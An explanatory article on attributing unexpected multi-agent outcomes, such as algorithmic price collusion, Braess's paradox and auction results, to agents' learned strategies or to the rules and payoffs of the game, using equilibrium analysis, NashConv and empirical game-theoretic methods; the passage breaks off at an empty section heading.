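# Tracing unexpected outcomes of multi-agent systems to the agents' strategies or to the rules and incentives of the game

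## What does it mean to trace an outcome to the agents or to the game?

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, here mostly computer programs, whose results depend on one another's choices. Such systems sometimes produce results that nobody asked for, such as sellers' programs settling on cartel prices, a group of agents breaking a rule together, or a market crashing. One kind of explanation attributes the result to the agents, which learned something harmful or failed to learn something useful. Another attributes it to the game, whose rules and incentives would have led almost any competent agent to the same result. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all tried to tell these explanations apart, which is difficult largely because it is hard to say exactly what each one claims.

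The most closely studied case is a simulated market with two firms, each of which has a program that sets its price. In every period, the program observes both firms' last prices, picks a new one and receives the profit. Nobody instructs the programs to cooperate, and they can communicate only through their prices. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that such programs nevertheless end up charging high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt that market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods each. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation and updates it after each period. Competition in a single round would give a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The average pair settled roughly two thirds of the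 way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Several things could be behind this.

- The learned policies. Each program may have acquired a way of pricing that keeps prices up, for instance by answering a price cut with a price cut.
- The learning algorithm. Another method might end up elsewhere in the same market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes agents that raise prices as soon as they are able to, which Q-learning agents do not do.
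- The rules. Each firm sees its rival's last price, and both firms move at the same moment, over and over.
- The payoffs. Each program earns its own firm's profit, and customers do not all desert the dearer firm.
- The deployers' choices. A deployer is the person or firm that chooses an agent, its objective and its settings, and gains or loses by its play. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people hand their pricing to a program, the program had learned to cooperate and to punish a rival's price cut for one period. A firm could have written the same rule by hand.

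### A game with two prices

A much smaller game is enough to define the terms. Two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or low price once, at the same time.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
| A charges low | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

The rules of a game (or "game form") specify who acts and when, what information and choices each agent has, and how the agents' combined choices lead to a result. Preferences are not part of the rules. The payoffs are the rewards each agent receives for each possible result. A policy, or strategy, is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Agents in this game have nothing to observe, so a policy is either a single price or a probability of charging each price.

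A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given the other agents' policies. If B's price is high, A earns 12 with a low price and 10 with a high one. If B's price is low, A earns 6 with a low price and 3 with a high one. A low price is A's best response whatever B does, so it is a dominant choice, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, and the only one here is for both sellers to price low. Both would prefer the 10 they would each earn if both priced high, but neither can bring that about by changing only its own price.

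Mutual low prices in a single round follow from the payoffs if the agents are competent enough to find their best responses. Mutual high prices don't, because each seller who charges a high price against a high-priced rival has a best-response gain of 2, meaning it could earn 2 more by switching. Something else must keep prices high, and it is easy to build several mechanisms that would.

Both programs could end up charging the high price for several reasons, and an observer who sees only the prices cannot tell which one applies. One company might own both sellers and reward each program with their combined profit. Each program then receives 20 if both prices are high, 15 if one is high and one is low, and 12 if both are low, so the high price is dominant even though the rules are the same as before. Alternatively, the original rewards might stay in place while the rules add automatic price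 matching. Whenever the prices differ, the higher price drops to the lower one and both sellers earn 6. A high price then earns the same as a low one against a low-priced rival, and 10 instead of 6 against a high-priced one. It is also possible that the game is unchanged and the programs tried the low price too seldom to learn that it earns 12 against a high-priced rival. Finally, the sellers might meet repeatedly, so that each can respond to the other's last move, which changes what counts as an equilibrium.

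### Smith's scheme

Experimental economists faced the same problem with human traders. Vernon Smith set out a way to address it in his 1982 article *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* and restated it briefly in his 1994 essay *Economics in the Laboratory*. An experiment has an environment, which consists of the endowments, preferences and costs that give people a reason to trade. It also has an institution, which consists of the messages traders may send, the rules on who learns what, and the rules under which a message becomes a binding contract. Participants' behaviour is a function of both. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on Smith's work (Healy, 2026), divides the article's experiments into those that vary the environment and those that vary the institution.

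The scheme carries over to learning agents with some adjustment.

| Smith's term | In a laboratory market | With learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Traders' endowments, preferences and costs | The number of agents, their costs, and their payoffs |
| Institution | Permitted messages, information, conditions for a binding contract | The rules: order of moves, available prices, visible information, how prices turn into sales |
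| Behaviour | What participants do | The learned policies, and the learning algorithm behind them |

Smith could choose the environment and the institution but could not design the participants. When the participants are programs, someone also chooses the learning algorithm, including how much it experiments and how heavily it weighs future profit, so the deployer should be listed as a separate cause. Some behavior could come from either the rules or the deployer's design. A program may ignore its rival's last price because the market's rules hide it, or because a programmer left it out of the program's inputs when designing it. The resulting policy could be identical in both cases.

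The payoffs in the rules may also differ from what the agents pursue. Smith paid participants so that the experimenter would know what they wanted. Healy's conditions for this to work are that participants understand how actions lead to rewards and that the rewards outweigh whatever else they care about. A Q-learning program meets the second condition by design, because its algorithm works only on the reward, but a language model that reads a payoff table in its instructions may not. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tests this with a game in which four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each has two possible actions, and the payoffs can conflict with the role, for example by rewarding pollution. In one condition the agents see the payoffs of all 16 combinations of actions, and in another they must infer their incentives from a story.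 Showing or hiding the table changes the information in the rules but not the payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that current language-model agents are not very strategic, so their apparent cooperation in such games may reflect an inability to pursue a goal rather than a willingness to cooperate.

Smith's early work shows how the scheme is useful. In the 1940s Edward Chamberlin gave Harvard students cards with buying values or selling costs and let them walk around the room making deals. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) recounts that the volume of trade exceeded the competitive prediction in 39 of 46 sessions and never fell short of it. Prices varied from deal to deal and usually averaged below the predicted price. Chamberlin concluded that competitive theory was a poor guide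 to realistic markets, where nobody knows the equilibrium price. Smith kept the cards but changed the institution. Buyers and sellers called out bids and offers for everybody to hear, and the market reopened for several trading "days" with the same values and costs. Prices now moved to the competitive level, and they still did when Smith varied the supply and demand schedules, even with only six to eight traders.

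This is good evidence that Chamberlin's result depended on the trading rules, but it does not show which rule mattered. Smith had introduced public bidding and repeated trading days together, and either might have caused most of the difference in results.

### Two meanings of "unexpected"

An outcome can be unexpected because the designer did not foresee it or because equilibrium theory does not predict it, and one can be true without the other. Smith's first session produced the outcome that competitive theory predicts, yet he later wrote that he was "still recovering from the shock of the experimental results."

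In the two-price game, a designer who reasons that both sellers prefer 10 to 6 may be surprised when they settle on low prices. A game theorist would not be, because the payoffs explain the result. If the sellers settle on high prices in a single round, the theorist has something to explain, but a deployer who wrote "always charge high" into both programs does not. What a designer foresees or wants also depends on who the designer is. The sellers might well call collusion a success. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by what the system is supposed to do, and on that basis defines collusion as cooperation in a setting, such as a market, where cooperation is unwanted.

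A departure from equilibrium rules out the simplest explanation from the game, that every agent is already doing the best it can given what the others do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each partner's policy in 1,024 trained pairs of programs. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one program could have earned more by switching to its best response, so an explanation of the high prices has to include something about how the programs learned. Finding agents at an equilibrium is weaker evidence that the game explains the outcome, because they may have reached it by luck, design or imitation, and many games have more than one equilibrium.

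### Attribution is a comparison

Saying that the rules caused an outcome means that the outcome would have been different under certain other rules, with the agents and payoffs specified in some way. Anyone making this claim has to state the other rules, because whether it is true depends on them.

Suppose someone blames the low prices in the two-price game on the payoff of 12 that a seller earns by undercutting. Whether the claim holds depends on the payoff that would replace the 12. If it is 11, the claim fails, because 11 still beats 10 and the low price remains dominant. If it is 9, a high price becomes the best response to a high price, so mutual high pricing becomes an equilibrium. Mutual low pricing also remains an equilibrium, because 6 beats 3, so this change permits high prices without guaranteeing them.

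The comparison also depends on what stays in place. Suppose a market has both automatic price matching and a common owner who rewards combined profit, the two arrangements described earlier. Price matching can still sustain high prices without the common reward, and the common reward makes the high price dominant even without price matching. Someone who removes one arrangement at a time could conclude that neither matters, but removing both returns the sellers to the original game, where the low price is dominant.

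Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this dependence in *Agents that Matter*, which measured how much each member of a team of language-model agents contributes. In one test, an orchestrator assigned work to the other agents on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on the video game Minecraft. When the researchers removed agents, the measured importance was concentrated in indispensable roles such as the orchestrator, with an evenness score of 0.58, where 1 means a perfectly even spread. When they kept every role filled but replaced an agent's model, GPT-5.4, with GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose to 0.93. Both scores are valid, because removing the orchestrator may stop the team from running at all, whereas replacing its model still leaves an agent to assign the work.

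The outcome under study must be defined just as precisely. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, agents that made diagnoses more accurate could also make the team's conduct less ethical by the researchers' measure. A single score for an agent's "importance" would hide the difference between these two effects.

### Frozen policies and renewed learning

In systems whose parts adapt, the answer also depends on whether the agents can learn after the change. A frozen-policy test changes a partner, a rule or a price but keeps the agents' policies fixed. A re-learning test makes the same change and lets the agents adapt to it.

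If two programs have learned to charge the low price in the two-price game and a government then starts paying 4 to any seller who charges the high price, the high price will earn 14 against a high-priced rival and 7 against a low-priced one. The low price will earn only 12 and 6. Programs that resume learning and try the high price often enough will switch to it, while frozen programs will keep charging the low price. Someone who observed only the frozen programs would wrongly conclude that payoffs have no influence on prices.

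The pricing simulations show the reverse pattern, in which the change has a large effect at first and adaptation undoes part of it. The test is rematching, which pairs a program with a partner from a separate training run to see whether it still behaves the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning off. On their index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had rematched their programs with learning on. By Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account, the programs' extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further periods. (One index measures prices and the other profits, so the figures are not directly comparable.) The test with learning off shows that a program does not carry high prices with it to a new partner, while the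 test with learning on shows that this algorithm and this market together can produce them again. Either result alone could easily lead someone to attribute the high prices to the wrong cause.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, draw a formal distinction that corresponds to this one. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have settled on their policies, so they cannot respond to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before they choose, so they in effect play a new game. In their example, a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university, and a firm uses a hiring system that observes only that decision. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected well-being is either −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two were playing. If a lottery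 decides who attends, and the firm knows this, a degree no longer reveals anything about the worker. The hiring system then always offers a job, and the worker's expected well-being is 4.25. The two interventions differ in more than their timing, so timing alone does not explain the difference in well-being, but the example shows that the hiring system's response can be a large part of an intervention's effect.

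Hammond and colleagues compute that response by assuming that agents choose best responses. A re-learning test on real programs instead uses whatever the learning algorithm actually does. This is more realistic, but the test then measures the combined effect of the new rule and the old learner. If prices stay high after a rule change, the rule may be irrelevant, or the programs may have been slow to adapt to it.

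The better test depends on the question. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* argues for freezing the agents on practical grounds. Q-learning is too slow for a live market, so firms would train a program in simulation and deploy the finished policy. Frozen agents are unsuitable for measuring the lasting effect of a new auction format or market rule. *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* (2014) argues that the effect of such a change should be estimated once the system has reached equilibrium. This is difficult because outsiders almost never observe the agents' strategies, only the resulting bids or reports.

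### Cause, responsibility and remedy

People who ask why a market produced cartel prices often want to know what caused the prices, who is responsible for them, and what would lower them. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) separate cause from responsibility within a single formal model. They look back at one course of play and identify the players who caused the outcome, whether or not those players knew it. They also define strategic responsibility, which takes account of what the players knew as the game unfolded, and forward responsibility, which concerns all the ways the game could go. For example, a small online shop that rents its pricing program from an outside provider may help cause a market-wide price increase even if the owner had no idea how the program would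 interact with its rivals. The provider, which supplies many such shops, may have known much more.

Responsibility may also belong to a group without dividing neatly among its members. One open problem in multi-agent AI, according to Hammond, Chan and colleagues, is how to assign moral responsibility and legal liability for harms that no single system caused. Formal work such as *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects models of cause and effect with models of what groups of agents can bring about, partly so that researchers can compare definitions of group responsibility. Courts must still make a legal and moral judgment about how much knowledge or control to require before holding a firm liable, and a causal finding is one input to that judgment.

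A remedy can work without removing the cause. If two programs charge high prices because they never learned that undercutting is profitable, a regulator could still bring prices down with large enough fines for high prices, which change the payoffs but not the learning algorithm. Identifying the cause correctly also doesn't guarantee that a remedy will last. High prices in the simulated market depend heavily on which two programs trained together, which suggests splitting up the pairs. This would remove most of the price increase if the programs were frozen, but the rematching results suggest that part of it would return if they kept learning.

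## Which outcomes do the rules and payoffs allow?

The rules and payoffs determine which sets of policies are Nash equilibria, so the first test, before examining the agents, is to work out the equilibria and compare them with what happened. If every equilibrium is bad, the game is the most likely cause, because competent agents that settled on any equilibrium would have settled on a bad one. If there are both good and bad equilibria, the rules and payoffs alone do not explain the outcome, and the analyst has to find out what led the agents to one rather than another.

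### A road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described the standard example of a game whose only equilibrium is bad. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road, but with the wide one first. In equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route and everybody needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, because if one route had more drivers, some of them would save time by switching.

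The government then builds a link from A to B, so short that it takes no time to drive. The narrow road to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so reaching B through A is always faster than taking the 45-minute road. For the same reason, every driver who reaches A saves time by crossing to B and finishing on the other narrow road. Everybody now drives Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes.

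No driver has made a mistake, because the new route is the best choice whatever the others do. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on drivers guessing one another's plans, and almost any learner that compares travel times would find the new route. This is about as strong as equilibrium evidence against a set of rules can be, though it still assumes that each driver minimises their own travel time. A controller who could assign routes would send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route, for an average of about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than before the link existed.

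The price of anarchy expresses this loss as a ratio: the total cost (here, travel time) in the worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest total cost that any assignment of choices could achieve. The ratio is 65/65, or 1, before the link is added and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, afterwards. It measures how much a group loses under a given set of rules because its members choose for themselves. It does not compare different sets of rules or identify a remedy. Closing the link or persuading drivers to ignore it would bring travel times back to 65 minutes, and a well-chosen toll on the narrow roads would reduce them to 64.7.

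### One fine, two equilibria

In the two-price game from the previous section, the low price is dominant, and a seller who undercuts a high-priced rival earns 12. Suppose the sellers join a trade association that fines any member 4 for charging low while the other charges high. The fine reduces the undercutter's profit from 12 to 8.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 8 |
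| A charges low | A earns 8, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Both-high and both-low are now both equilibria, just as they were when the payoff for undercutting fell to 9 in the earlier example.

Which equilibrium the sellers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will charge high with probability p, a high price earns A 3 + 7p on average and a low price earns 6 + 2p, so the high price is better only if p is above 0.6. (In a third equilibrium, both sellers charge high with probability exactly 0.6, but a small change in either direction leads them away from it.) If two learning programs begin by trying each price half the time, the low price earns 7 on average and the high price 6.5, so they will probably drift to low prices. If their deployers start the same programs at high prices 90% of the time, they will probably stay high. The rules, payoffs and learning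 algorithm are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the starting probabilities.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Repeating the game can have the same effect as the fine. In the repeated game, the sellers face the original payoffs in every period, no period is known to be the last, and each seller sees the other's past prices. Each seller values profit in the next period at δ times the same profit now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient seller.

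Let both sellers follow a policy that economists call grim trigger: charge high as long as nobody has ever charged low, and after the first low price charge low forever. If neither undercuts, each earns 10 in every period, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A seller who undercuts earns 12 once and 6 in every later period, which is worth

12 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

A seller gains nothing by undercutting if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 12 − 6δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. With δ = 1/2, for example, high prices are worth 20 and undercutting is worth 18. With δ = 1/4, high prices are worth 13.3 and undercutting is worth 14, so a seller would undercut. The threat is credible because charging low is a seller's best response to a rival who will charge low forever. If δ is below 1/3, no other threat would keep both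 prices high permanently. A seller can always secure 6 per period by charging low, so permanent low prices are the harshest punishment available.

The repeated game has many more equilibria. Charging low in every period is one at any discount factor. Sufficiently patient sellers could also sustain an uneven pattern in which both charge high for two periods and A alone undercuts in the third. A would then average about 10.7 per period and B about 7.7, which B would accept because the alternative is 6. More generally, by the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can observe one another's past actions, virtually any combination of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome, provided the game can produce it and it gives each player more than they could secure alone.

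This makes attribution much harder. Proving that high prices are an equilibrium of a repeated market does little to explain them, because low prices and nearly everything in between are equilibria too. The theorem doesn't explain how agents would find any of these equilibria or coordinate on one. That part of the explanation has to come from the agents, their history or their deployers.

Equilibrium analysis can still rule out some explanations. Two programs that give no weight to future profit (δ = 0) cannot be keeping prices high by threatening to punish price cuts, however orderly their prices look. Neither can sellers who never find out what the other charged, even indirectly from their own sales. The threat also fails if both sellers know that round 100 is the last. A price cut in round 100 cannot be punished, so both will cut then. Since both will cut in round 100 anyway, a cut in round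 99 cannot be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If high prices persist under any of these conditions, the analyst should look at how the agents learned.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Trained agents rarely sit exactly at an equilibrium, so researchers measure how far away they are. A common measure adds up the agents' best-response gains. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use it under the name NashConv:

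NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Here σ is the set of policies in use, σ₋ᵢ is the policies of every agent except i, uᵢ is what agent i earns, and σᵢ′ is any policy that agent i could switch to. In a single round of the original two-price game, NashConv is 4 when both sellers charge the high price, because each would gain 2 by undercutting the other. It is 3 when only one charges the high price, because that seller would gain 3 by cutting its price and the other is already playing its best response. It is 0 when both charge the low price.

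A large NashConv means that competent self-interest in that game cannot fully explain the outcome, as with nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs of pricing programs. But NashConv depends heavily on which game the analyst uses to compute it. Two sellers who follow grim trigger charge the high price in every period. Their NashConv is 4 under the payoffs of a single round but 0 in the repeated game with δ = 1/2. An analyst who used the single-round figure would wrongly conclude that the sellers had failed to learn, when the threat of punishment keeps them both at the high price.

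A NashConv near zero means that no agent could gain much by changing its policy alone. The outcome may still be bad for everyone, as it is for Braess's drivers, and the agents' behaviour may not resemble an equilibrium. Suppose undercutting in the two-price game earned 10.01 instead of 12. NashConv would be only 0.02 when both agents charge the high price, but both charging the low price would still be the only equilibrium. A learner that could not detect a difference of 0.01 might keep charging the high price indefinitely.

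The total also doesn't show how the gains are spread. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) instead score a set of policies by its regret, the largest gain any one agent could make by switching policy. Both measures require finding each agent's best response, which can be a hard search problem. A weak search misses profitable switches and makes the agents look closer to equilibrium than they are.

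### When the game exists only as a simulator

Nobody can write down the payoff table of a realistic auction or financial market, but researchers often have a program that simulates the auction or market. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman and others have developed since the early 2000s, builds a payoff table from simulation runs.

1. The analyst chooses a small set of strategies for each agent.
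2. The simulator runs each combination of strategies many times, and the analyst averages what each agent earned. The resulting table is the empirical game.
3. The analyst solves the table for its equilibria, as with any other game.
4. The analyst looks for further strategies that would earn more against a candidate equilibrium, adds any that turn up, and goes back to the second step.

The survey by Wellman and colleagues illustrates this with three bidders and three goods, sold one after another to the highest bidder at the price bid. Each bidder's strategy is to bid 30%, 50% or 70% of the value the next good would add to the goods it already holds. Because the bidders are interchangeable, only ten of the 27 strategy combinations need to be simulated. If all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 50% earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70% earns 28.9. All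 three bidding 30% is therefore an equilibrium, and the only one in which nobody randomises. Low auction revenue can thus arise without collusion.

The number of bidders is part of that explanation. With five bidders, each earns 37.6 when all bid 30%, but a bidder who alone switches to 50% earns 39.2, so everyone bidding 30% is no longer an equilibrium.

#### Strategies missing from the table

An equilibrium of the empirical game is an equilibrium only among the strategies included in that game. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder who offers 40% against two who offer 30%. It earned about 50.5, less than the equilibrium payoff of 51.5, so the equilibrium still holds with that strategy added. It might not hold if the game included a bidder who plans ahead for the later auctions, since none of these strategies do so.

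Omitting strategies can lead an analyst to attribute an outcome to the wrong cause. For example, an analyst of the repeated two-price game with δ = 1/2 might first include only "always high" and "always low". The table gives the row seller's total discounted profit.

| | Against always high | Against always low | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Always low | 24 | 12 | 18 |
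| Grim trigger | 20 | 9 | 20 |

High prices are an equilibrium when the table includes grim trigger, because two sellers who both use it earn 20 each and either would get only 18 by switching to "always low". If the table for the same game includes only the first two strategies, "always low" is dominant. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the game leads to low prices and that any high prices must come from defective agents.

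Adding strategies to the table can also make its equilibrium a worse approximation to an equilibrium of the full game. In a four-strategy example from the survey, a player at the table's equilibrium can gain 3 by switching to a best response in the full game when the table holds one strategy, 4 when it holds two and 5 when it holds three. The gain drops to zero only when the table holds all four.

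#### Noise in the payoffs

The entries in the table are averages of random runs, and small errors in them can create or destroy an equilibrium. In the three-bidder auction, each bidder earns 36.8 when all bid 50%, and a bidder who switches alone to 30% earns 36.9. A slightly unlucky set of runs would make the switch look unprofitable and add an equilibrium that the real game does not have. Wellman and colleagues call this a spurious equilibrium. They generated 100 random auction games and estimated each from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulations per combination. With 100 simulations, many of the apparent equilibria were spurious, and the number fell steadily with more simulations.

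If every payoff in the table is within ε of its true value, then each true equilibrium appears in the table as at least an approximate one, where no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. Any combination of strategies that meets this 2ε limit in the table leaves no agent able to gain more than 4ε in the true game. These bounds tend to be very cautious. In a small two-bidder auction with 20 simulations per combination, the general formula allowed payoff errors of up to about 5.6, too large to be useful given the size of that game's payoffs. Wellman and colleagues then used bootstrapping, which resamples the existing runs to see how much the estimate varies. They found with 95% confidence that an agent could gain less than 0.72 by switching away from the estimated equilibrium, and the true figure was 0.01.

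Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. It cannot reveal a strategy that nobody included or a feature of the real market that the simulator lacks. Wellman and colleagues concede that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game to those of the full game, so confidence in that connection usually rests on experiments.

#### Testing a suspect rule

Despite these limits, the method can test whether a specific rule contributed to an unexpected outcome. In a trading competition, software agents played computer manufacturers that bought parts and sold finished machines over a simulated year. The agents in the first tournament bought far too many parts. One possible cause was that storage cost too little to discourage hoarding. Vorobeychik and colleagues (2006), as recounted by Wellman and colleagues, estimated a separate empirical game for each of several storage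 costs and compared the equilibria. Higher costs reduced purchases, but no cost they considered reasonable eliminated the problem. Cheap storage therefore contributed to the hoarding but did not fully explain it. The study varied only the storage cost, so it does not show whether other rules account for the rest.

#### Letting the computer find the strategies

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, a procedure that automates the search for missing strategies. Each agent starts with a single policy that acts at random. In every round, the procedure uses the current payoff table to compute a mix of existing policies for each agent, such as an equilibrium of the table. It then trains one new policy per agent to earn as much as possible against the other agents' fixed mixes. The training uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and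 error. The procedure adds the new policies to the table and runs the simulator to fill in the missing payoffs before the next round. If the mixes form an equilibrium of the table and training finds no policy that beats them, they are also an equilibrium of the full game, unless training missed a better policy.

With ten policies per agent, the table has 100 combinations for two agents and 100,000 for five. Training only against the current equilibrium tends to produce policies that do badly against anything else, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every earlier policy at least a small probability in the mix. They tested their methods on Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. NashConv fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and an older method called neural fictitious self-play eventually got closer to equilibrium. However, the policies from the new methods won more against a set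 of fixed opponents. NashConv doesn't capture this advantage because it measures only how exploitable policies are, not how well they exploit others.

A more serious limitation for attribution is that finding one equilibrium does not reveal the others. In the repeated two-price game, an exact version of the procedure would start from a random policy that ignores the rival's prices, so the best response to it is "always low". The best response to "always low" is again "always low", and the search can stop there. This is a real equilibrium, with a NashConv of zero, but the search never reaches grim trigger, because punishing a rival is profitable only if the rival reacts to it. An analyst who took the result as a complete list of equilibria would again conclude that the game cannot support high prices.

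Researchers have some ways to widen the search. Wellman and colleagues cite work in which the new policies maximise something other than their own profit, which can steer the procedure toward equilibria with chosen properties. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that are meant to be interpretable. This could help with attribution, since an analyst could read a policy to check whether it punishes price cuts. The entries in the table can also be whole learning algorithms that firms might choose, so that the table describes a game between deployers.

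### Learning that never settles

The main objection to this approach is that learning agents may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose a cheap imitator gains by matching a well-known brand's price, and the brand gains by charging a different one. If both charge a high price, the brand switches to a low one and the imitator follows. The brand then returns to the high price, the imitator follows again, and the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for each to choose between the two prices at random with equal probability. Agents that take turns switching to their best response never reach it, although over a long period each charges the high price about half the time.

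*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) examines such cases for two agents with two choices each. If the payoffs contain a cycle of best responses and the agents learn quickly enough, learning does not converge. Explaining this outcome therefore requires both the payoffs, which create the cycle, and the learning algorithm, which determines how quickly the agents learn.

Learning may be less likely to settle down as the number of agents grows. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew payoffs at random, held them fixed and let the players learn. Play settled down in some games, cycled in others and became chaotic in others still. For games in which each player has very many possible actions, they worked out which settings lead to a stable point, and found that the range of such settings shrinks to nothing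 as the number of players grows. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), by contrast, identifies a simple procedure that reaches an equilibrium without randomisation in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. The two results are compatible because the second applies only when the number of players is large relative to the number of actions. It also shows only that one suitable procedure exists, so agents that learn in some other way may still not settle down.

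A better learning algorithm may not remove the problem altogether. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, every learning procedure without randomness or memory has starting points from which the players do not end up at an equilibrium. In these procedures, the current policies alone determine the next ones. The theorem does not cover programs that experiment at random, as Q-learning programs do, and some random procedures do converge to approximate equilibria.

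Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, qualify the theorem further. The theorem's proof depends on a game with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and on a demanding definition of convergence. For games without such coincidences, they describe procedures that always converge. One moves the players in a straight line toward an equilibrium, but someone must first compute that equilibrium, which computer scientists believe is intractable in general. After seven decades of attempts, nobody has found a procedure with manageable steps that reaches an equilibrium in every game.

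An outcome away from equilibrium is therefore weaker evidence against the agents than it first appears. They may have learned badly, or most learners might fail to reach equilibrium in that game. The type of game often helps the analyst tell which. Convergence results exist for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and for potential games, in which a single quantity improves whenever any one agent makes itself better off. Braess's road network is a potential game, so drivers who switch to faster routes one at a time cannot cycle forever, and the slowdown can still be attributed to the added link. Repeated pricing games generally have no such guarantee, so the analyst has to run the learning algorithm and observe the outcome.

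## What happens when only the agents or only the rules are changed?

In a laboratory or simulated market, researchers can change the agents while keeping the rules and payoffs fixed. If very different agents produce the same outcome, the rules and payoffs are enough to explain it across that range of agents. If the outcome changes, something about the original agents mattered under those rules. Researchers can also keep the agents and change a rule. If the outcome then changes, the old rule mattered for agents of that kind.

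Changing only the agents and changing only the rules can each point to a cause of the same outcome. For example, if a cartel price disappears with a different learning algorithm and, separately, under a different rule, it depended on both the original algorithm and the original rule. Neither experiment supports conclusions about untested agents or rules.

### Traders who bid at random

Smith's markets had reached competitive outcomes with only a few human traders, and economists usually credited the traders' pursuit of profit. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the humans with programs that had no strategy, which economists now call zero-intelligence traders.

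*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how Gode and Sunder compared two kinds of trading program with graduate business students, using the same auction rules and five different patterns of supply and demand. Twelve traders took part in a continuous double auction, where buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out offers at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an offer meet or cross. Each buyer had a private value for every unit and each seller a private cost. The programs picked whole-number prices at random between 1 and 200. "Unconstrained" programs could pick any of these prices, even one that would lose them money, while "constrained" programs picked only prices at which they would not make a loss.

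Allocative efficiency is the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible. If a buyer who values a unit at 100 buys it from a seller whose cost is 60, the gain is 40, whatever price they agree on. Efficiency was close to 99% both in markets with human traders and in markets with constrained programs, but about 90% or less in markets with unconstrained programs.

High efficiency in this auction therefore doesn't require traders who learn, remember or plan. The result doesn't show that the students traded without thinking, or that thinking is useless in other markets. The students' memory or strategy probably did affect another outcome in the same experiment. Their profits tended, weakly, to move closer to the equilibrium prediction from one trading day to the next, while those of the random programs showed no such trend. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*,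 makes the general point that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

It is less clear whether the rule against losses belongs to the market or to the traders. The improvement from about 90% to 99% comes from the rules if the market rejects loss-making bids, but from a very basic competence if traders avoid such bids themselves. Experimenters can enforce the limit because they assign the values and costs, but the operator of an ordinary market doesn't know what a unit is worth to each buyer, so outside the laboratory it makes more sense to credit the traders. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, accordingly describe the discovery as showing that a double auction needs only the weakest elements of rationality.

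### Efficient trades at the wrong price

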